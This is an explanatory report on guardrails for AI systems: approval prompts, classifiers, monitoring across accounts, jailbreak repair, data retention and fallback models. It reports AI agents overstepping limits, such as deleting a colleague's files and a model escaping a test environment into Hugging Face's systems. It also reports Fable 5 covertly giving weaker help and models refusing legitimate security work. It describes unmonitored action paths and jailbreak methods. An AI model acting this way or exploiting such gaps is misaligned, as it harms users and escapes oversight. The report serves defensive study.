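A guardrail can also propose a correction. If a command would let every user on a computer change a file, AgentTrust suggests a version that lets only the owner change it.

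### Replacing the approval prompt

Coding agents originally left these judgments to people, asking the user to approve each command. This works if the user reads each prompt, but Claude Code users approve 97% of them. They are more careful with larger decisions, rejecting 39% of Claude's plans. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic found that many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, and in practice such a program can do almost anything.

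To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so people protecting their own files might do better. The refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if approval becomes a habit.

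Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. In this "auto mode", actions that only read files run immediately, as do edits inside the project, which the user can undo with version control. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Hiding the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and hiding the results keeps instructions planted in them from reaching the classifier. A version Anthropic tried that received only the tool calls missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

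OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 ran in the sandbox without review. A separate agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user about the other three. The paper lists blocked network requests, edits outside permitted folders and visits to new websites among the actions that need review.

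The table gives the companies' published miss rates. The tests used different actions and product versions, so they don't show which product is safer.

| Product | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
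| Claude Code | Synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections of three serious kinds | 0.7% |

Codex, like Claude Code, seldom interrupts ordinary work. Its reviewer denied 0.9% of requests that users had approved.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without unacceptable drawbacks.

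### When nobody has stated the limits

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results from an independent test of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The benchmark had 128 jobs, such as cancelling tasks and deleting old files, and defined which items the agent was allowed to change in each. When the agents proposed changing something else, Claude Code's checker approved it 54% of the time, Qwen Code's 80% and Codex's 93%. The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions, so there was no clear evidence that they could tell permitted actions from forbidden ones.

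These actions were harder to judge than the commands in the companies' tests, because many of them looked routine. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments, and it tried to delete a colleague's files along with the user's. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's files, but the request didn't say so. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

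Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change, and sent the same actions back to the checkers. The table's miss rates cover all the forbidden actions for Codex and Qwen Code and all 24 for Claude Code.

| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
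|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's first figure is higher than the earlier 54% because its checker gave different verdicts when rerun on the same 24 actions. Its exact rates are unreliable because the sample is so small, but all three checkers improved greatly once they were given the limits.

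The missing information doesn't explain every mistake. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. By that standard, the classifier should have stopped an agent that guessed which files to delete. Using a stronger model didn't help Codex or Qwen Code distinguish what the user had authorised from what the agent had chosen on its own.

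Showing a checker the tool results didn't help when the requests left the limits unstated. In a common test across nine models, the miss rate went from 58% to 62%. Once the requests stated the limits, the miss rate fell to 9%, and adding the tool results reduced it to 2% because they showed who owned each item. Claude Code loses this benefit by hiding tool results from its classifier. A system could give the classifier verified facts from those results, such as an item's owner, without the rest of the text.

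Stating the limits also changed what the agents proposed. When all three agents repeated the 128 jobs with clear limits, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. A sentence such as "delete only my own files in the test folder" may therefore help users more than a better guard model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studies the same problem by varying only the wording of requests, for example by referring to "the old one" when several items fit.

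### Which actions reach the check at all

These error rates cover only actions that the guardrail inspected. Toyoda and colleagues built a tool called guardscope to measure how many actions a guardrail never inspects. It first analyses a control's source code and documentation to predict which of the 15 paths from an agent's decision to its effect the control can check. It then runs a real harness through a fixed set of 15 actions and compares the control's records with what happened on the computer.

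The comparison uses a sensor in the kernel, the core part of the operating system that handles every program's access to files and the network. If the control recorded a decision about an action, guardscope counts the action as "checked". If the sensor detected that the action took effect but the control recorded no decision, the action "bypassed" the control. An action counts as "prevented" if something else stopped it, such as a block on network traffic. Before each run, guardscope confirms that the control can block an action it should block, so that a control that failed to start doesn't produce false results. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.

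Toyoda and colleagues compared eight arrangements, and the table covers the main ones. It leaves out paths whose coverage depends on how a company sets up its system. A gateway is a checkpoint between an agent and the servers that provide its tools.

| Where the control sits | Paths it can check, out of 15 | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over the web | 1 | Full content of the tool call |
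| Gateway for all tool servers, with other network traffic blocked | 3, plus 1 prevented | Full content of the tool call |
| Inside the harness | 5 | Tool name, its inputs and the session |
| Inside the harness, plus a gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | Files and network addresses, but not the tool or session |

An agent can act through five paths that only a guardrail in the kernel detects. They include background programs that keep running after the agent's command has finished and jobs that the agent schedules for later. Combining a gateway with checks in the harness gives the guardrail more information about the actions it already detects, but doesn't help it detect actions through these five paths.

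In the test runs, the harness and gateway together checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs, reading credentials and connecting directly to the network. ActPlane, a kernel control, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls, although a kernel control could in principle detect them. Adding ActPlane to the harness and gateway would therefore have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues didn't test that combination.

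The researchers chose the 15 actions to represent different types, so the finding that 8 escaped doesn't mean that about half of a real agent's actions would. The actions covered only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analysing the designs. Guardscope also doesn't measure whether a control made the right decision about an action it checked.

Even an accurate guard model can stop only the actions it checks. If it checks half of the harmful actions and stops 90% of those, it stops 45% overall. An attacker who can steer the agent onto an unmonitored path can avoid the guard model completely. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier test in which many actions that changed something never reached one product's classifier. Codex's reviewer also doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox, but the sandbox itself limits the damage. An operator who leaves a path unchecked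 needs a similar limit on it, such as read-only database credentials.

### Delay, and what to do without a verdict

Automatic checks are slower than rules but much faster than people. In load tests, half of the calls to Uber's guard model took about 25 milliseconds or less and nine in ten took under 62, not counting network delays. If each check takes a tenth of a second, checking 500 tool calls adds 50 seconds, which hardly matters over several hours of work. If a person took one minute to answer each of the 720 approval requests in OpenAI's example, the agent would spend 12 hours waiting. Revision adds more delay than a simple verdict because the agent must write a new plan and the guard model must read it.

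Sometimes a guard model gives no verdict because it crashes, can't be reached or refuses to answer. The system must then either "fail open", which lets the action proceed, or "fail closed", which stops it. AgentTrust fails closed by sending the action to a person or a second policy for review, and its developer wrote 13 automated tests to confirm that an internal failure never counts as approval. If the agent is running overnight with nobody watching, no person can review the action, so the operator also needs to decide what happens then.

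Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, which can make a broken checker look accurate. When Yang and colleagues replaced the usual checking model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the number of forbidden actions approved fell from 10 to 1 out of 24. But Opus 5.5 had refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the slower second stage of checking. The number of permitted actions blocked, measured on a separate set of 224, rose from 23 to 134.

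Whether a system should allow an action (fail open) or block it (fail closed) when the guard model is unavailable depends on what the action could do. Letting an agent search public documentation unchecked carries little risk, but letting it delete a database could be disastrous. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to overload or crash the guard model, since that would switch off the protection. Failing closed removes that incentive, but attackers can still make the guard model fail to disrupt the user's work.

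## Watching behaviour across many requests

The guardrails described so far judge one exchange, one session or one action at a time, but some misuse is visible only across many of them. One example is distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's outputs. A single request to explain the reasoning behind an answer is harmless. But according to Particle News, Google found a campaign that had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to copy its reasoning, and disabled the accounts involved.

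An attacker can also divide a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. A fraudster might ask for a friendly message from a recruiter in one conversation, a form that collects bank details in another, and a translation of both in a third. Each request has ordinary business uses, so a classifier that checks each conversation separately is unlikely to block any of the three.

Repeated probing is hard to recognise from a single prompt. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. A monitor that compares the prompts can use the hundreds of near-copies as evidence of an attack.

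When several accounts coordinate, each one contains less of the evidence. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to produce short comments and political cartoons criticising US technology policy and tariffs. OpenAI banned the accounts for running an influence campaign. Checking the cartoons one at a time would have given no reason to block them, since plenty of people criticise tariffs.

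### How a provider connects the requests

A provider can keep a running risk score for each account and raise it after repeated refusals or requests that fall just below a classifier's blocking threshold. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, someone who sends 200 harmless requests has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, so one flag means little. If the errors were independent, the chance of five or more would be below one in ten million. In practice they aren't independent, because a toxicologist whose work triggers the classifier today will probably trigger it again tomorrow. Several flags are therefore a good reason to examine an account, but not to ban it automatically.

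A monitor can look for divided tasks by having a language model summarise each conversation and then read all of an account's summaries together. It can look for coordinated accounts by converting the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and grouping the closest ones. Fifty accounts that send three requests each may look unremarkable until most of their requests fall into the same small group. However, summaries leave things out, possibly including the one sentence that revealed the user's purpose.

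People usually make the harder decisions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that automated systems flag accounts and conversations, which trained staff then assess in context. According to a summary of the same post in The AI Brief, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that the company's investigators also try to identify who is behind the activity.

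A provider can also take milder steps than a ban, such as a warning or closer checks. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI has its GPT-6 Astra model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and gives its monitoring systems more context on those users. An account's past behaviour can therefore affect a decision made in real time, while most of the other measures come later.

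| Measure | When it acts | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter refusals for a high-risk account | During the next request | Harm from that request |
| Offline classifiers, summaries and clustering | After the response | Nothing until a person or another system acts on the findings |
| Account ban | After detection, and often after human review | Further use of that account |
| Retrained classifier | Often 1 to 10 days after someone discovers a jailbreak | Use of the same or a similar jailbreak by anyone |

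### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how these parts work together in the protections introduced with Claude Opus 4. The protections are meant to stop people with basic scientific training from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the real-time classifiers initially covered only biological weapons.

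Anthropic expects such a person to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. On that assumption, one leaked answer matters much less than a jailbreak that keeps working. Anthropic therefore tries to make universal jailbreaks hard to find, detect any that people find, and repair its classifiers quickly.

Offline classifiers check conversations after users have received the responses, so they can use more time and computation than real-time classifiers. This makes them more accurate, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that they can't intervene right away. Anthropic uses them to find jailbreaks, estimate how often the real-time classifiers fail, and count false positives. It also planned to test whether they could identify users who had bypassed the real-time classifiers by running them on traffic from its bug bounty programme.

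Attackers' repeated attempts give these monitors plenty of evidence. In Anthropic's public contest in February 2025, participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader to get through the sixth of the eight questions. Even those who had answered seven needed at least three more hours for the last.

Anthropic learns of some jailbreaks from sources outside its own traffic. At the time of the report, its bug bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also hires companies to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model.

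Once Anthropic has an example of a jailbreak, it uses a language model to write many variations and retrains the classifier on them. The company tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, divided by date. Training on variations of the older half reduced the success rate of attacks in the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier also wrongly flagged 21.5% of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. Attacks that exploit a more basic weakness may need a new kind of defence, which could take weeks or months to build.

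Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This was a judgment rather than a measurement, but a simple formula gives an idea of what it requires:

share of days exposed ≈ days to notice and repair a jailbreak / average days between new jailbreaks

To keep a system exposed no more than one day in ten, new jailbreaks can appear at most once every 50 days if each takes five days to notice and repair, or once every 100 days if each takes ten.

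Anthropic estimates that a jailbreak would still be available on 6 to 12 days of a 60-day project. That would frustrate someone who needed steady advice, but a well-prepared person could save up questions and ask them while a jailbreak worked. Anthropic says its protection is weaker if a small amount of help is enough, and it provisionally left short bursts of help out of its main analysis.

A jailbreak is also harder to deal with if its finder keeps it secret. Anthropic considered this unlikely to cause lasting trouble, because the attacker would have to find the jailbreak well before bounty hunters and anyone else looking. However, bounty hunters missed the universal jailbreaks that expert red-teamers found in Anthropic's first classifier cascade. If bounty hunters miss a secret jailbreak, offline monitoring may be the only part of the system that could detect it.

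### What monitoring has caught

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned more accounts than this in total, but included only those with enough detail to study the attackers' techniques. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Google also disables malicious accounts, and Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private-sector organisations around the world to copy its models. These figures can't show what share of misuse the companies catch, because they exclude undetected operations.

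The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) show how much damage can occur before a ban. One espionage group, which Anthropic links to Russia, used Claude to target more than 20 organisations. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. Before Anthropic disrupted the operation, the group had stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

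In another case, suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group used a stolen AI API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A stolen key makes detection harder because the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. The same attackers went from first access to bulk data theft at one software company in only hours. A ban after a day of review would have come too late for that company, though it could still have protected later targets.

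Except for one case of distillation, all the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos-class models. Stronger safeguards may partly explain this. But the report covers December to August, and Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so attackers had less than three months of that period to use it.

A single provider may also see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models for different parts of their work. Information from other companies can reveal some of what a provider misses. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), OpenAI began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, and later passed on further warning signs to other companies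 and the authorities.

### The cost in privacy

A monitor can only compare conversations that have been stored. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. However, both OpenAI and Anthropic have offered some business customers zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and responses after processing them. Classifiers can still check each request, but the provider can't search past requests for a pattern.

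In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that conversations with Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability be kept for 30 days, including when customers use the models through another company's cloud. It argued that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

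Keeping conversations for thirty days is a compromise for security as well as privacy. The weapons projects that Anthropic worried about in 2025 could last for months, so early conversations might be deleted before later ones made their purpose clear.

In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), the research firm Forrester objected that the rule overrode contracts customers had already negotiated and gave them no way to opt out. Forrester also raised the possibility of government access, noting that the 30-day period matched one in a White House executive order. This objection is weaker because, by Forrester's own description, the order concerns companies voluntarily sharing models with the government before release, not customers' conversations.

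The practical objections are more substantial. Banks, law firms and drug companies handle information that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many regulated companies found it hard to use models with data retention. A company may also have to notify every client and change contracts when it adds another company that stores sensitive data.

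OpenAI made a similar point in August, when it announced Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that customer content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it, for example to appeal.

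In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems examine the data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer's staff. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models released in November, still lists 30-day retention as the default, though eligible companies can use zero retention temporarily while Anthropic introduces the new system. The CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change.

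Leaving the data with the customer should work well against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, because the customer's security team has a strong reason to investigate. It offers less protection if the customer is the attacker. It may also slow improvements to classifiers. Anthropic's retraining method starts from examples of real jailbreaks, and a provider that can't read a flagged conversation can't use it as an example unless the customer hands it over. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges for such systems.

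OpenAI's terms also allow it to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice. It can then keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them, if it reasonably needs to do so to investigate or prevent severe risks.

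## What happens when a request or response is blocked

The operator chooses what a real-time guardrail does when it flags a request or response, and that action affects the user within seconds. Monitoring across many requests mostly leads to decisions about accounts, often days later.

| Form of block | What the system does | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal before any output | Stops the request before the model writes anything | A notice, or an empty response |
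| Response cut off midway | Stops the model while it is writing | Part of an answer |
| Redaction | Removes the offending part, such as a card number | The rest of the answer |
| Fallback | Gives the request to a less capable model | A complete answer, possibly a worse one |
| Pause | Waits for the user to edit, approve or cancel | A decision to make |
| Refused tool call | Doesn't run the agent's action | Work that continues another way, or stops |

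Redaction works better for personal data than for dangerous instructions. An answer is usually still useful with a payment card number removed, but instructions for making a weapon may be almost as dangerous with one step missing.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard a response that is cut off midway, because a reader could mistake it for the whole answer. If the developer has turned on fallback, a second model takes over. When the text is streaming to the user, the second model continues from what the first one wrote, so a single answer can come from two models. If the application waits for the complete response, the second model starts again from the beginning.

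A block can also affect later turns, because the flagged passage stays in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* therefore tells developers to remove or rephrase that turn, or clear the conversation. With fallback on, Anthropic's software keeps track for about an hour of which model took over and tries to send later requests straight to it.

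The user may not have written the text that triggers a block. The checks on Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. If someone asks for a summary of a long report, one page about malware could trigger a block.

### Telling a guardrail's block from the model's own refusal

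Developers need to know whether a guardrail or the model declined a request, because the remedies differ. If a classifier blocked it, another model may answer. If the model refused, Anthropic's automatic fallback doesn't run, and explaining the purpose of the request may work better.

When Claude itself refuses, it writes an ordinary response explaining that it can't help, and the software treats this like any other answer. When a classifier intervenes, the response has a separate "stop reason" field set to "refusal". A second field usually names the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology, but can be empty. A request with invalid input produces an error code instead. The arrangement was less clear-cut in June, when Anthropic told developers that the model's own refusals could carry the same stop reason and that the policy area identified the classifier.

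Classifier blocks are easy to overlook because the software counts them as successful responses. A company that monitors only error rates won't notice them, and in a large batch job each one is marked "succeeded". Testing tools may also label blocks differently. For example, Inspect, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports a final classifier refusal as "content_filter".

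Evaluators can spoil a test of the model by confusing the two kinds of refusal or by not noticing that a fallback model answered. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because some of their prompts were refused or sent to a weaker model. A score that includes the weaker model's answers measures the product customers use but understates what Fable 5 can do.

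### Fable 5's launch and the hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app told the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions. Developers using the API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. Mythos 5, released at the same time but only to vetted partners, used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

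Anthropic made the filters broad on purpose. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the new ones sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic worried that well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research, and that its models had become much better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy depends on such shells, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

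Users soon found blocks that were hard to defend. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after the launch, though it worked normally by the time the article appeared. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who complained that the classifier treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. The 5% figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology, so the share of sessions affected could have been close to 100% for an immunologist.

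Another safeguard caused more anger, although it affected far fewer people. Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, and didn't tell the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the system card's original description. The methods included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations and applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

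Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the hidden limits "appalling" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

Late on 10 June, one day after the launch, Anthropic agreed to make its safeguard on frontier AI development visible. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, like those about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic also apologised and revised the system card on 11 June. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard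 could target a narrower set of requests, which let it release the model quickly with few false positives.

This argument has some merit, since attackers do learn from each visible block. But secrecy also harms honest users, because an engineer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the problem is hard, the model is weak or a safeguard has interfered. The 0.03% figure also understates the harm, because anyone working on AI had reason to doubt their answers, even if the safeguard never touched their requests.

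Making the safeguard visible didn't answer Howard's objection. Anthropic still restricts this work because it worries about speeding up other developers whose powerful systems might lack comparable safeguards, though it says it isn't sure how severe the risk is. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

### Why Anthropic blocks harmless requests on purpose

Many of Fable 5's wrong blocks were by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model's classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of requests that they block even though the requests are probably harmless. This means setting the blocking threshold below the score at which requests start to look harmful.

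Suppose the requests that Anthropic most wants to stop score 0.7 or more, and it sets the blocking threshold at 0.5 to leave a margin. An attacker who finds wording that lowers every score by 0.1 can get answers to requests that would have scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Those requests all fall within the margin, so the attacker gains little. Anthropic still blocks a dangerous request that would have scored 0.7, because it now scores 0.6. The drawback is that Anthropic also blocks harmless requests that score between 0.5 and 0.7.

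Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
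| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, though some blocks still occur |

The margin can grow or shrink. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after a suspension prompted by US export controls, with a stricter cybersecurity classifier that also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

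In August, by contrast, Anthropic made its biology filter less restrictive. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and could give clinicians more help with their work. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate.

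Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students. Anthropic argues that harmful and beneficial research can look alike in these fields. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. An attacker can describe a dangerous project as beneficial research of this kind.

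Anthropic defends the broad launch filter mainly by saying that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. This is a good argument for users in other fields. Biologists also lost little compared with a delay, because they could still use Opus 4.8. The argument justifies a temporary restriction, but it gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thinks the concentration of these capabilities is harmful in itself because it slows scientific progress.

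Refusals are a more urgent problem for security staff, who may be working against an attacker in real time. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with fewer restrictions that it could run itself. The switch delayed its response.

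Most companies lack the expertise that let Hugging Face switch models during an incident. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse requests and to have a substitute ready. Bianco also argues that attackers avoid refusals by choosing less restricted models. Some do, but the attackers Anthropic banned had chosen Claude despite its safeguards. It is unclear whether a classifier or the model's training caused the refusal in the Hugging Face case, so it is hard to say which one the provider should change.

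### Switching, billing and appeals

By December 2026, the rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 depended on why a classifier had flagged the request.

| Reason for the block | What happens in Claude's apps | Charge for a block before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | No |
| Dual-use biology or chemistry | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Frontier AI development | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
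| Attempt to extract the model's reasoning | No model answers | Yes |

The app shows a notice and labels the response with the name of the model that wrote it. The app stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If they do, the original request may trigger the classifier again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation and the user can edit the message or send it to another model. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may also block the request.

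API developers still have to turn on fallback to another model. They can use the model Anthropic recommends for each kind of block or choose up to three themselves. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so a busy service needs enough capacity on both models.

The last kind of block can surprise developers, because many applications ask a model to write out its reasoning before answering, and a classifier may treat this as an attempt to copy the model. Anthropic advises asking for a short explanation or a summary of the evidence instead. If a classifier also blocks the reworded request, the developer can contact support with the request's ID.

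Anthropic charges for some blocked requests because this makes large-scale attacks on its safeguards more expensive. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked biology request of 50,000 tokens would cost 50 cents, and the customer would pay separately for the Opus response. If the block comes midway through a response, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already written, whatever the reason for the block. It gives a credit towards the cost of loading the conversation into the second model.

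An ordinary user who disagrees with a block can report it through a "Send feedback" button. Anthropic uses these reports to narrow the safeguards, which may help with later requests but doesn't reverse the block. Security professionals whom Anthropic has verified can report suspected false positives through a separate form, according to an approval email published by Fintable (2026), and Anthropic's staff then review the specific block.

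### Why most blocked users are probably innocent

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones.

Correct blocks = 100 × 0.95 = 95

Wrong blocks = 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

Share of blocks that concern a harmful exchange = 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

The filter makes few mistakes in either direction, but it still makes about 53 wrong blocks for every correct one because nearly all traffic is harmless. The mail provider's false alarms have the same cause. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption.

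| Assumption | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Filter catches every harmful exchange | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| Filter wrongly flags 0.005% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| Filter wrongly flags 1%, as with a large safety margin | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 exchanges are harmful instead of 100 | 9,500 | 5,000 | 66% |

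Reducing wrong flags helps a great deal, while catching more attacks barely changes the result. The last row matters because nobody knows exactly how common harmful requests are, and the rate surely differs between subjects. A block for attempted fraud may be much better evidence of bad intent than a block for biological weapons, because more people attempt fraud.

In the original example, a block raises the chance that an exchange is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 54. That is enough reason to withhold the most capable model's answer, but not to accuse the user. It is also a reason to fall back to a less capable model, so that the 5,000 people the filter wrongly flags still get an answer.

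The same arithmetic makes Anthropic's billing rule harder to justify. Anthropic charges for early blocks only in the categories where it measures the fewest false positives, but most blocks can still be wrong when the false-positive rate is low. Anthropic's biology announcement also defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's intended scope. A virologist's legitimate work is within that scope, so blocking it wouldn't count as a false positive. Most of the people who pay for blocked biology requests may therefore be harmless.

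### Access for people who can prove who they are

A classifier can't determine from the text alone whether a penetration tester has the client's permission. Trusted-access programmes therefore check users in advance and relax some of the filters for those they approve.

Anthropic's main programme for security work has had three tiers since October 2026. Members use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with adjusted safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

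| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
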